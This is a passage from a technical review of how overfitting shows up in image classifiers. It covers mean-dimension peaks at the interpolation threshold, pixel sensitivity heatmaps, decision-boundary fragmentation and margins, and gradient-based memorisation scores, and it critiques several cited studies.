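- Q is the variance of the network's output.

The 1 is the value a purely linear function would give. A − B measures how much interaction the activation function creates. q/Q compares the size of the weights with the size of the output they produce, so it is large when the weights are large but mostly cancel each other. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies both q and Q by 100 and leaves the BMD unchanged.

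With a linear activation, σ(z) = z, the slope is always 1, so A is 1. B is the variance of a standard normal variable, which is also 1. The difference is zero, so the BMD is 1 for any weights. This makes sense because flipping a pixel in a linear network changes the output by the same amount whatever the other pixels are.

For the activation function tanh, A is about 0.464 and B about 0.394. To see what q/Q can be, one needs the formula for Q:

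Q = 0.367 p + 0.027 q

Here p is the average of v_k², where v_k is the linear weight of pixel k, summed over all hidden units. The first term is the variance of the part of the output that is linear in the pixels. The second is the variance of the remainder, which contains all the interactions and behaves like random noise added to a linear model.

We can therefore read the BMD as an average of the mean dimensions of the linear part and the remainder, weighted by their shares of the variance. The mean dimension is 1 for the linear part and, for tanh, about 3.6 for the remainder. In a very small network the remainder accounts for only 7% of the variance, so the BMD is 1.18. For the BMD to reach 2.5, the remainder would have to account for nearly 60%. The BMD of this model cannot exceed about 3.6, however badly the model overfits.

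### The peak in theory

With weak regularisation and three training images per pixel, the BMD peaks at exactly the same network size as the test error. With the squared error loss, this size is N = P, which gives one output weight per training image. With the cross-entropy loss, which is more usual for classifiers, it is the size at which the hidden units first allow perfect separation of the two classes. The peak is lower with cross-entropy, where the scale of the BMD graph ends at 1.45, compared with 2.6 for the squared error.

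Demyanenko and colleagues explain that the noise-like remainder forces the network to overstretch its weights to fit the data. A larger network can fit the same data with weights that cancel less. Huang and Deng similarly explain that no setting of the weights fits the training data below the threshold, and that the first few solutions, which appear at the threshold, are especially sensitive to noise. Far above the threshold, the random feature model becomes equivalent to a well-regularised linear model, and its BMD slowly falls to 1.

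The theory also includes cases where the BMD doesn't track overfitting. With the best λ for each network size, the test error falls steadily as the network grows, but the BMD still rises to a peak and then falls. With a very large λ, the BMD is low but the network predicts badly.

When there are many more training images than pixels, such as 10 or 30 times as many, a second BMD peak appears where the number of hidden units equals the number of pixels. The test error has no peak there. At this size, some combinations of the hidden units almost cancel in the linear part of the output. Large weights on these combinations raise q but add little to Q. Stronger regularisation removes the peak at the interpolation threshold before it removes this one.

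Demyanenko and colleagues don't expect the second peak to be visible in realistic settings, since modern deep networks are rarely so small compared with their training sets. But the condition isn't very unusual for simple models. A random feature model with 784 hidden units would meet it on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, or about 77 images per pixel.

### The peak in trained networks

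The experiments cover three kinds of network:

| Network | Training images | Random labels | What varied | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random feature model | 5,000 MNIST digits, odd or even | 0% or 10% | Hidden units | 20 |
| Two-layer network (tanh) | 20,000 MNIST digits, ten classes | 20% | Hidden units | 20 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ten classes | 15% | Channels per layer | 5 |

In all three, the BMD peaked around the size at which the training error reached zero, close to the peak in the test error. The peak is therefore not specific to random features or digits. For the networks with ten classes, Demyanenko and colleagues computed the BMD of each class's log-probability and averaged the results. Adding the same function to every score would not change these values.

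The theory predicts the position of the peak better than its height. *Methods of statistical physics for explaining neural networks performance* (Demyanenko, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, has graphs with BMD scales up to 17.5 for the random feature model, 10 for the two-layer network and 25 for ResNet-18, all much higher than the formula's maximum of 3.6 for tanh. In the ten-class networks, some of the interaction may come from the conversion into log-probabilities, just as softmax created interactions in Hoyt and Owen's digit classifier.

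The random feature model had a clear BMD peak even with no wrong labels, although its peak in test error was less pronounced. With 10% wrong labels, the BMD fell more slowly after the peak. The experiments that show the peak in the two-layer network and ResNet-18, however, all used noisy labels. Demyanenko and colleagues warn that standard training with stochastic gradient descent can greatly reduce the peak even without explicit regularisation, so they added label noise to restore it.

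Label noise also explains why small networks had a higher error on the training images than on the test images. In a random feature model trained with 20% wrong labels, most of the excess came from the wrongly labelled images. A small network often predicts the true class for these images, which counts as an error in training. As networks approach the threshold, they learn the false labels as well.

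In random feature models trained on 200 correctly labelled digits, stronger regularisation (a larger λ) lowered the BMD peak. It also smoothed out the peak in the test error, as the theory predicts.

Adding training images moved the BMD peak to wider networks, again with correct labels. This is good evidence that the peak follows the interpolation threshold rather than a fixed width, because a larger training set takes a larger network to fit.

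Changing a network's size changes many things at once, but Demyanenko and colleagues ran an experiment with the size fixed. They trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on completely random labels, then for 200 epochs on the correct ones. The longer they trained it on random labels, the higher its final test error and BMD were. So the BMD can differ between networks that have the same architecture and the same final training data.

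To test whether the peak exists only on inputs that look like television static, the researchers repeated the measurement on the two-layer network with three other kinds of input: Gaussian pixels, pixels drawn uniformly between −1 and +1, and real training images with one pixel redrawn at random. The peak was at the same width every time. The curves for Gaussian and binary pixels were identical, which fits the theory, because the formula depends only on the mean and variance of independent pixels.

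The result for training images matters most because it connects the static to the data, but it has two limitations. The researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison covers the peak's shape but not its size. They also redrew the pixel while ignoring its neighbours, the same shortcut they criticise in Hahn and colleagues' swapping method.

The numerical value of the BMD depends on how the images are prepared. Scaling the training pixels to run from −5 to 5 instead of −1 to 1 changed the BMD values but not the pattern. BMD values from studies that prepare their images differently are therefore not comparable.

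The random starting weights seem to matter less. Demyanenko and colleagues measured the mean dimension of 18 sets of CIFAR-10 networks, each trained from 30 different starting points. The variance across starting points was between 0.025 and 0.075 in 15 of the sets (a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.27) and between 2.7 and 4.3 in the other three. Before training, the variances ranged from 2.8 to 792, so training made the mean dimension much more consistent.

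### What the heatmaps show

The BMD is the sum of the pixels' total indices divided by the variance. Demyanenko and colleagues mapped these indices for four two-layer networks of different widths, trained on 20,000 MNIST digits with 20% wrong labels. In small networks, a few pixels dominated the map. Near the BMD peak, a large fraction of the pixels in the centre of the image were bright. In networks larger than that, fewer pixels were bright. The researchers suggest that the classifier loses "focus" at the threshold and responds to fewer patterns once it has more than enough parameters.

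They also summarise each map with a single number, which they call the (rescaled) participation ratio:

n × Σ τ_i² / (Σ τ_i)²

Here n is the number of pixels and τ_i is the square root of pixel i's total index. If m pixels contribute equally and the others nothing, the ratio is n/m, so it is 1 when all pixels contribute equally and n when only one contributes. Despite its name, the ratio is higher when fewer pixels participate. For an MNIST image in which 196 of the 784 pixels contribute equally and the others nothing, it would be 4.

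For the earlier example f = 2s₁ + s₂s₃, the total indices are 4, 1 and 1. Their square roots are 2, 1 and 1, so the ratio is

3 × (4 + 1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1)² = 18/16 = 1.125

This is close to 1, although the first pixel's total index is four times as large as either of the others, because the τ_i are square roots of the total indices. Using the total indices themselves would give a ratio of 3 × (16 + 1 + 1) / 6² = 1.5. The participation ratio as defined therefore makes maps look more even than the heatmaps do, since the heatmaps show the total indices.

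The curve of participation ratios is better evidence than the heatmaps because Demyanenko and colleagues averaged it over 20 runs, whereas the heatmaps come from a single run and show only the output for the digit 0. However, the paper's text gives no values for the ratio, so it is hard to say how large the effect is. It would also help to know whether the spread appears for digits such as 1, whose strokes cover much less of the image.

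### Is the network losing focus?

The researchers rescaled each heatmap so that its brightest pixel has the value 1. A pixel that looks brighter in one map than in another may therefore have a lower total index. Suppose a small network has three pixels with total indices 10, 1 and 1, and compare two possible networks at the threshold:

| | Total indices | After rescaling | Participation ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
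| Small network | 10, 1, 1 | 1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Threshold, first possibility | 5, 3, 3 | 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.02 |
| Threshold, second possibility | 100, 60, 60 | 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.02 |

The two possibilities have the same heatmap and the same participation ratio. In the first, sensitivity has moved from pixel 1 to the other pixels, which could be called a loss of focus. In the second, the output has become more sensitive to every pixel, including pixel 1.

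The BMD curve helps to choose between them. The BMD divided by the number of pixels is the average total index as a share of the output's variance. This average rises towards the threshold, so pixels on average gain sensitivity relative to the variance, rather than sensitivity only moving from some pixels to others. Drawing all four heatmaps on one scale, with each total index divided by its network's variance, would show which pixels gain most.

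There is a second reason for doubt, which concerns interactions. A total index counts every interaction in full for each pixel involved, so adding an interaction among many pixels makes a map more even. Compare these two functions of three pixels:

| | 3s₁ + s₂ + s₃ | 3s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + 5s₁s₂s₃ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance due to each pixel alone | 9, 1, 1 | 9, 1, 1 |
| Total indices | 9, 1, 1 | 34, 26, 26 |
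| Participation ratio | 1.32 | 1.004 |
| Mean dimension | 1 | 2.39 |

The second function has an almost uniform map and a much higher mean dimension. But it still contains everything in the first function, and the first pixel still has the largest effect on its own.

The random feature model suggests that this may be what happens at the threshold. From the calculation by Demyanenko and colleagues, one can work out the total index of each pixel in a large tanh network:

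τ_k² = (0.367 v_k² + 0.098 q) / D

The first term differs between pixels and shows which ones the linear part of the network uses. The second is the same for every pixel, so it adds a uniform grey background to the map. When the network overstretches its weights, q grows relative to the v_k² and the background becomes brighter relative to the pattern. Beyond the threshold, the background fades again. According to this formula, these changes can occur even if the network keeps relying on the same pixels.

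Under the formula, the background would be as bright at the edges of the image as in the centre, but the heatmaps are brightest in the centre. This difference is possible because the two-layer network also trains its first layer and so can treat pixels differently, but it means the formula can't fully explain the heatmaps. A direct test would be to plot first-order indices, which measure the variance due to each pixel alone, beside the total indices, as Hoyt and Owen did for their classifier. If the first-order map kept its pattern near the threshold, interactions would explain the spread, but if it also spread out, "losing focus" would be a fair description.

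The heatmaps also show the network's response to images of random black and white pixels. Pixels at the edges of an MNIST image are black in nearly every training digit, but half of them are white in the images used to compute the BMD. A map of total indices computed around real digits could look different, even if the mean dimension computed around those digits peaked at the same width.

### Flipping random pixels

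Demyanenko and colleagues tested whether the greater sensitivity makes predictions easier to change. They trained two-layer networks on 20,000 MNIST digits with 20% wrong labels. They then took test images that a network had classified correctly and flipped the signs of randomly chosen pixels until the predicted class changed. Averaged over 40 runs, the number of flips needed was lowest at the width where the BMD was highest.

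This measurement goes beyond the BMD by flipping pixels in real digits and counting changes in the predicted class instead of changes in a log-probability. But both measurements flip random pixels, so some agreement between them is expected.

The paper is wrong to present this as a test of robustness to adversarial attacks. An attacker chooses the most damaging change, while most random flips land on pixels that matter little. For the same reason, the number of flips doesn't measure the margin, which is the distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary.

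Two classifiers with 100 pixels of +1 or −1 illustrate the difference. The first looks only at pixel 1 and predicts A if it is positive. The second predicts A unless the sum of all the pixels is negative. Take an image in which every pixel is +1, and flip the pixels in random order without repeating any:

| | Pixel 1 only | Sum of all pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips needed to change the class | 50.5 on average | 51 |
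| Flips needed by an attacker | 1 | 51 |
| Margin | 1 | 10 |

The two classifiers look equally robust under random flipping, although one has ten times the margin of the other. In trained networks, robustness to random flipping may well correlate with margin, but finding out requires measuring the margin directly, which the next section covers.

### Flat minima

Networks of the same size can fit the same training data and still differ in how well they predict new data. This may be because some reach flatter minima, where the loss rises less when the weights change slightly. Demyanenko reports that training methods designed to find flat minima improve predictions across a range of architectures and datasets. If a high mean dimension were a general sign of overfitting, one might expect these methods to lower it.

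Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with replicated SGD, which trains several copies of a network at once (three here) and penalizes each copy's distance from their average. The copies are unlikely to all get stuck in the same narrow minimum. The penalty increases during training until the copies merge, and their average becomes the final network.

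| Network | Mean dimension, standard | Mean dimension, replicated | Test error, standard | Test error, replicated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 2.56 | 29.54% | 26.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 7.24 | 19.17% | 17.20% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 8.55 | 21.58% | 19.23% |

Replicated training lowered the mean dimension of LeNet-5 but raised it for the two deeper networks. Hahn concludes there is no systematic relationship. The LeNet-5 result seems reliable because repeating the experiment changed the values by no more than 0.1.

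The test errors are less certain, because another chapter of the thesis gives the standard-training errors of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 nearly swapped. If that chapter is right, replicated training hardly changed ResNet-101's error and helped DenseNet-121 even more than the table shows. Either way, DenseNet-121 predicted better with a clearly higher mean dimension.

This result is compatible with the BMD peak. Hahn measured the mean dimension on combinations of pixels in real images, using the log-probability of the correct class. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly or almost perfectly, and the labels had no added noise. But the result limits what one can infer from the peak. A rise and fall in mean dimension within one family of networks can mark the threshold, but when two networks both fit their data, the one with the lower mean dimension isn't necessarily better.

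Hahn also compared pixel maps of two LeNet-5 networks, measuring how much knowing a pixel's value changes the distribution of the network's loss. After standard training, the values were almost uniform, from 0.062 to 0.070. After replicated training, they ranged from 0.02 to 0.055. The network with replicated training also had lower test error, 25.34% compared with 27.73%. The pixel rankings in the two maps were very similar, with a correlation of 0.907.

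For photographs of horses, however, the correlation was only 0.294. The standard network's map highlighted the ground, while the other network's map faintly showed the outline of a horse. This is consistent with the idea that a network that predicts worse has a more even map. But the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the measure reflects statistical dependence rather than sensitivity, so a pixel can score highly just because it is correlated with a neighbour that the network uses.

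### How general is the peak?

Few studies have followed up the heatmaps directly. In the 2025 thesis, Demyanenko restates the theory and experiments and adds that the BMD reflects tendencies built into the architecture, since computing it requires no training data. Other recent research is relevant mainly because it raises doubts about how often networks go through the threshold and how much a single average can reveal.

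*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance. It is no longer expected with SGD and early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data too closely, and it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Demyanenko and colleagues didn't use early stopping, so training could continue until their networks overfit. The spread of pixel contributions may be just as rare in networks trained for practical use.

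A quite different measure also supports the fall in BMD beyond the threshold. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses, separately for training and test images. It found that, among networks that told cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, larger ones don't necessarily learn more complex functions on unseen images. This makes it less likely that the fall in BMD is an artefact of using static as input.

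Different mixes of interactions can produce the same mean dimension, however. A mean dimension of 3 could mean that all the variance comes from groups of three pixels, or that 98% comes from single pixels and 2% from groups of 101. Using a different definition of interaction, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks of many architectures have strong simple interactions and strong very complex ones, but weak ones in between. If this also holds for variance on random inputs, the rise in BMD at the threshold could come from a small amount of very complex interaction. Such interactions could also account for much of the spread in the heatmaps.

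## What happens to the boundary itself when a network overfits?

The BMD peak shows that pixels interact more in a network's scores near the interpolation threshold, at least on random inputs. It doesn't show what happens to the decision boundary, because two classifiers can make identical decisions with very different scores. Several groups have examined the boundary more directly by drawing slices through it, measuring its distance from training images or estimating its size.

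### Slices through the decision regions

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 1 to 64, where 64 is the standard width. They trained one set of networks on correct labels and another with 20% of the labels wrong. With wrong labels, the test error reached a low at width 4, peaked at width 10 and then fell again.

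Three training images define a plane in the space of all images, and colouring each point of the plane by its predicted class shows the decision regions. The fragmentation score is the number of separate patches of colour, averaged over 1,000 such planes. With 20% wrong labels, the score peaked sharply near the network width where the test error peaked. With correct labels, the score still had a small peak at about width 7 although the test error had none, so the boundary can break up slightly without visibly harming the predictions.

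The score doesn't count regions in the full space, because two patches of the same class may be connected outside the plane.

Each mislabelled image needs a patch of the wrong class around it, but the widest networks fit almost all the wrong labels with far fewer patches than networks at the threshold. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the fragments at the threshold are unnecessary for fitting the labels and come from instability. To test for instability, they compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and recorded how often the networks predicted the same class at points in these planes. Agreement was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped near the threshold. This drop is consistent with Huang and Deng's comparison of the threshold to a critical point.

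Even standard ResNet-18s with a test accuracy of 95.3% predicted the same class at only 83.7% of the points, so their boundary maps may well differ between training runs too.

When Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images with shuffled or random pixels, the predicted class hardly varied. The BMD uses similar inputs, and it can still peak on them because it divides by the variance of the output, however small. A high BMD therefore doesn't imply that the boundary is fragmented among such inputs.

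*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) reports that well-trained networks have almost linear boundaries. This doesn't contradict the fragmentation, because Yao drew the boundary between cats and dogs in the space of a network's last-layer features, not in pixel space. The final step from those features to the scores is linear, so the boundary between two classes has to be flat there. More interestingly, complicated structures appeared in Yao's pictures late in training and then vanished.

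### Margins around wrong labels

Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far 5,000 images were from the edge of their decision regions, averaging over ten random directions for each image. From width 10 upwards, the median distance grew with width, even for mislabelled images. This distance isn't the margin, and neither is the number of random pixel flips in the previous section, because a random direction rarely leads to the nearest boundary point.

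Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, searched for the nearest boundary point to each image. For each rival class, they minimised the distance to a point where the two class scores were equal to within 0.001. They did this for 10,000 training images per network, which required about 8.9 million minimisations per dataset. The search can miss a closer point, but it finds real boundary points instead of extrapolating from the gradient.

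The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks were convolutional. Theunissen and colleagues trained some of the networks on clean data. For the others, they corrupted 20% of the MNIST images or 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, either by giving the images wrong labels or by replacing their pixels with random noise and keeping the labels.

The average margin grew with network size for every kind of image. Mislabelled images had much smaller margins than correctly labelled ones in the same network, and their presence also reduced the margins of the correctly labelled images. Geometry partly explains this. If a network fits two images with different labels, a straight line between them must cross the boundary, so their margins cannot add up to more than the distance between them.

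Wrong labels put differently labelled images close together. Suppose the nearest neighbour of every MNIST image shows the same digit, and 20% of the labels are wrong, chosen evenly among the other nine digits. The chance that an image's label differs from its neighbour's is then 20% if the image is correctly labelled and about 98% if it is mislabelled. No network that fits these labels, however large, can give such pairs large margins.

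This explanation doesn't work for noise images, which also had small margins. In MNIST, they were at least 10 units away from any image with a different label, so their margins could have been larger. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that there is little pressure during training to move the boundary further from such isolated images. The noise images hardly affected accuracy on new MNIST digits, so a small margin isn't always a sign of poor predictions.

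These results support the second half of the expected pattern, in which margins increase as networks grow beyond the threshold. They can't show whether margins reach a minimum at the threshold, because almost all the networks were large enough to fit their training data.

### Sensitivity at real images

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured sensitivity to all the pixels together. They took the derivative of every class's probability with respect to every pixel, squared the derivatives, added them up and took the square root. The result, averaged over test images, is the Jacobian norm. In one experiment, they compared 2,160 fully connected networks that all classified the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. Networks with a smaller Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. They found the same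 pattern on all four datasets they studied.

They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Training on random labels increased both the norm and the gap, while data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) reduced both. Counting how many linear regions a path near an image crosses was less useful, because larger networks have more units that can switch on or off.

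Why does the Jacobian norm work? With two classes, let F be the score difference and p the probability of one class. Then

∇p = p(1 − p) × ∇F

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the boundary, where p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A test image near the boundary therefore counts about 25 times as much as a confidently classified one with the same score gradient. So the norm partly measures how many test images the network is unsure about, and it isn't surprising that the norm predicts errors. Novak and colleagues found that the norm was less predictive when computed from scores. They also found some misclassified images with extremely small norms, as expected when a network is confidently wrong.

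*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the relationship to convolutional networks and reports that sensitivity predicts test loss even before training. An untrained network can't have overfitted, so part of the correlation must come from the architecture.

Novak and colleagues compared networks that had already fitted their data, so they didn't track sensitivity across the threshold. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, by Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, tracks it. They trained convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 for 4,000 epochs and measured the length of the gradient of the training loss at each training image. They also measured how quickly this gradient changed when they slightly altered the image's colours. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, both measures peaked at the threshold, at width 15, and then fell rapidly.

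Growing confidence could explain some of the fall, because it shrinks the loss gradient. But the wider networks also predicted the training label more consistently on altered copies of the image, which a change in confidence alone can't cause. The regions around the training images therefore seem to have grown.

Gamba and colleagues then varied the labels to see whether lower sensitivity always comes with better predictions.

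| Training data | Does sensitivity fall beyond the threshold? | Does the test error fall too? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 20% wrong labels | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, no added noise | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, 80% wrong labels in 20 of the classes | Yes | Only for the other 80 classes |
| CIFAR-10, all labels wrong | Yes | No, it stays close to guessing |

The last row shows most clearly that sensitivity peaks when a network can barely fit its labels, whether or not those labels are meaningful. The third row qualifies the conclusion that instability causes most of the harm, because when wrong labels are concentrated in a few classes, large smooth regions around the mislabeled examples harm predictions for those classes.

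The peaks don't always coincide exactly. In ResNet-18s trained with data augmentation, Gamba and colleagues found that the test error peaked before the training error reached zero. They suggest this happened because they couldn't adjust the network's size finely enough. Somepalli and colleagues, who also used augmentation, found that networks at the test-error peak had not yet fitted some of the wrong labels.

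A gradient averaged over images also says little about the worst case. The worst case is the Lipschitz constant, the subject of *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023). For a score difference F, it is the smallest number L for which

|F(x) − F(z)| ≤ L × ‖x − z‖

for every pair of images x and z. It guarantees a margin of at least |F(x)| / L. An average gradient length can only give a lower limit on L, so a peak in the average doesn't prove that L peaks. Nor would a peak in L prove that margins shrink, since L also grows when all the scores are merely scaled up.

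### Predicting test error from margins

If margins grow as test error falls, it should be possible to estimate how well a network will do without any test images. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues proposed roughly this procedure:

1. Estimate each training image's distance to the boundary with the linearised formula, at several layers of the network.
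2. Rescale the distances so that layers with large numbers don't dominate.
3. Summarise the distribution of distances at each layer and take logarithms.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the gap between training and test accuracy from these summaries.

Rescaling is necessary because you can multiply a hidden ReLU layer's outputs by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's predictions. Distances in that layer become ten times larger, but distances between images in pixel space stay the same.

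The predictions correlated very strongly with the actual gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) found a similar relationship among 100 convolutional networks whose test errors differed because their initial weights differed in size. A summary of each network's full distribution of normalised margins predicted which networks would have lower test error.

Theunissen and colleagues show how comparing networks by average margin can fail. Suppose a network has an average margin of 2 on ordinary images and 1 on noise images. Making noise images 20% of the training set lowers the overall average from 2 to 1.8, even if the network's predictions on new images are no worse. Average margins are therefore comparable only between networks trained on similar proportions of noise images. Margin distributions also have long tails, so a few very large margins can distort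 the mean.

An unrestricted margin also treats every direction as equally important, although new images differ from training images much more in some directions than in others. Suppose new images vary around a training image with a standard deviation of 1 in the first pixel and 0.01 in the second. Two linear classifiers both give the correct class a lead of 2 at the training image:

| | Weights (1, 10) | Weights (4, 0) |
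| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Distance to the boundary when only pixel 1 changes | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Errors on new images, assuming normal variation | 2.3% | 31% |

The ordinary margin ranks the wrong classifier higher. For the first classifier, the shortest path to the boundary changes almost nothing but pixel 2, which hardly varies. Measuring distance only along the direction of high variance ranks the classifiers correctly. In photographs, such directions would usually be broad patterns rather than single pixels, and principal component analysis can find them. The example is deliberately extreme, but it gives a reason to expect restricted margins to predict errors better. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel argue in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* that margins measured in the input space can also be useful predictors.

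### How much boundary is there?

A fragmented boundary should also be larger. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the boundary's size, which is a length for two-pixel images and an area for three-pixel images. They choose random points and count how many have a class change within a small distance ε. With two pixels, the points within ε of a boundary of length ℓ form a strip with an area of about 2εℓ. In a unit square with ε = 0.01, about 2% of points would lie within ε of a boundary of length 1, and about 6% within ε of a winding boundary of length 3.

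The study tested networks with different amounts of dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. It sampled 100,000 points in each of three parts of the input space and used a one-step attack to look for class changes. The table describes the convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

| Where they sampled | What happened as dropout increased |
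| --- | --- |
| Among all possible images | The results were too noisy to report |
| Around training images | The boundary shrank, usually to a minimum near the dropout rate with the best test accuracy |
| Around boundary points between training images of different classes | The boundary generally grew |

The second row fits the idea that overfitting makes the boundary more complicated near the data, but the third row doesn't, because accuracy was often improving while the boundary between the classes grew. For fully connected networks, the best accuracy sometimes coincided with a turning point in one measure and sometimes in the other. Some of these matches could be chance, since both curves are noisy and a turning point in either one counts as a match.

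"Around training images" also overstates how close the sampled points were. For MNIST, Burfitt and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts a typical sampled point about 3.2 units from its training image. They varied dropout rather than network size, so they didn't test whether the boundary is largest at the threshold.

Their attack limits how much each pixel can change, whereas the usual formula for the size of a surface needs the straight-line distance. They argue that the two distances differ only by a constant factor, and prove a theorem for a flat boundary with a random orientation. The theorem gives an average ratio of about 0.8 between the straight-line and per-pixel distances, but the straight-line distance is never the smaller of the two. The correct ratio is about 0.8√n for n pixels. The missing √n doesn't affect comparisons between networks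 on the same dataset, but the assumption of a random orientation might.

For a flat boundary with normal w, the exact ratio is

ordinary distance / per-pixel distance = (Σ |w_i|) / √(Σ w_i²) = √(n / P)

Here n is the number of pixels and P = n × Σ w_i² / (Σ |w_i|)², the rescaled participation ratio from the previous section with |w_i| in place of τ_i. If the normal depends equally on all 784 pixels, P is 1 and the distance ratio is 28. If it depends equally on 196 of them and not at all on the rest, P is 4 and the distance ratio is 14, so the strip around the boundary is half as thick at the same ε. A network whose sensitivity spreads over more pixels could therefore seem to have a larger boundary even if the boundary's size hasn't changed.

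None of these studies measured total indices and margins on the same overfitted networks. Demyanenko and colleagues counted random pixel flips instead of measuring margins, and the boundary studies didn't compute pixel indices. The closest comparison is between ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The BMD peaked near the threshold in networks with 15% wrong labels, and the fragmentation score did so in different networks with 20%. Measuring each margin as both an ordinary distance and a per-pixel distance would be useful. If the ratio rose towards the threshold, the boundary normals would probably be spreading over more pixels there, as the heatmaps of total indices suggest.

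## Can a pixel map tell a practitioner that a model has overfitted?

The BMD peak and the fragmented boundary near the interpolation threshold became visible because researchers trained many networks and compared them. A practitioner often has only one network and wants to know whether to trust it. That can mean three different tasks:

- **Detecting overfitting:** does the network do worse on new images than its training results suggest?
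- **Finding memorised images:** which training images did the network learn one by one, without a pattern that other images share?
- **Finding misleading pixels:** does the network rely on something that won't predict the class elsewhere, such as the way one hospital takes its X-rays?

Pixel gradients have been most useful for finding memorised images, but the methods that use them this way reduce each image's gradient map to a single number.

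### What one BMD value can show

The BMD requires no data, so Demyanenko and colleagues suggest using it as a black-box test of how close a network is to the threshold, and therefore as a signal of overfitting.

The evidence for the test is a peak in BMD across networks of different sizes, which a single value cannot show. A network that is too small to fit its data can have the same BMD as one far beyond the threshold. The level at which BMD settles in large networks also depends on the task and the architecture. Without other networks to compare with, a practitioner cannot tell whether a BMD of 5 is high.

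A single heatmap doesn't show whether a model has overfitted. The maps were concentrated on a few pixels in both small and very large networks, so a concentrated map doesn't show which side of the threshold a network is on. An even map could come from overfitting or from a task in which most of the image matters.

A practitioner could find the peak by training the same architecture at several sizes, but this requires the training data. Anyone with that data can usually set some aside and measure the test error directly. The BMD is therefore most useful in the unusual case where a developer has released several sizes of a network without the data. Even then, it can only locate the threshold, and the test error does not always peak there.

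### Following the gradient during training

The standard definition of memorisation, which Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2019, compares networks trained with and without an image. As *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) sets it out, the score of image i is

mem(i) = P(network predicts i's label, trained with i) − P(network predicts i's label, trained without i)

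If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", networks trained on it might predict "cat" 98% of the time, and networks trained without it 3% of the time. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.95. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score close to 0. Computing the score exactly means retraining the network for every image, so researchers look for substitutes that require less computation.

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, proposed one that uses saliency maps. Variance of Gradients (VoG) measures how much an image's map changes during training:

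1. Save K copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different times during training.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the input gradient of one class's score, averaged over the colour channels.
3. For each pixel, add up the squared differences between its derivative and its average derivative over the checkpoints, and divide by √K.
4. Average the result over the pixels, then standardise it using the mean and standard deviation for the image's class.

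(An ordinary variance would divide by K, but the ranking is the same when every image has the same number of checkpoints.) A pixel whose derivative is 5 at every checkpoint contributes nothing, while one whose derivative goes from 1 to 2 to 3 does. VoG therefore measures how much the sensitivity changes between checkpoints, not how large it is. Because VoG uses a single class's score, it can also pick up changes in a function added to all the scores, even though those changes don't affect any decision.

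In a two-dimensional example, the points nearest the decision boundary had the highest VoG. Photographs with high VoG tended to have cluttered backgrounds or unusual camera angles. Test images with high VoG had lower error rates than the rest when VoG was computed from checkpoints in the first three epochs, but higher error rates when it was computed from checkpoints in the last three. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the network learns easy images first, so the gradients of difficult images change most later in training.

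To test VoG on memorised images, 20% of the training labels were shuffled and a network was trained until it fitted every label. On CIFAR-10, the average VoG was 0.85 for images with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the others. On CIFAR-100, the averages were 0.82 and 0.54. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 50,000 images, even a difference of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 would have been significant.

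VoG looks like a weak detector of wrong labels because the two groups' scores overlap heavily. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54, both much larger than the difference of 0.23 between the means. If the scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen image with a shuffled label would have a higher VoG than a randomly chosen other image only about 60% of the time, or 63% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages are rough estimates, since Agarwal and colleagues don't report them and the real distributions are probably skewed. VoG seems better suited to finding difficult images, which is the main use its inventors propose.

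### How sharply the loss bends

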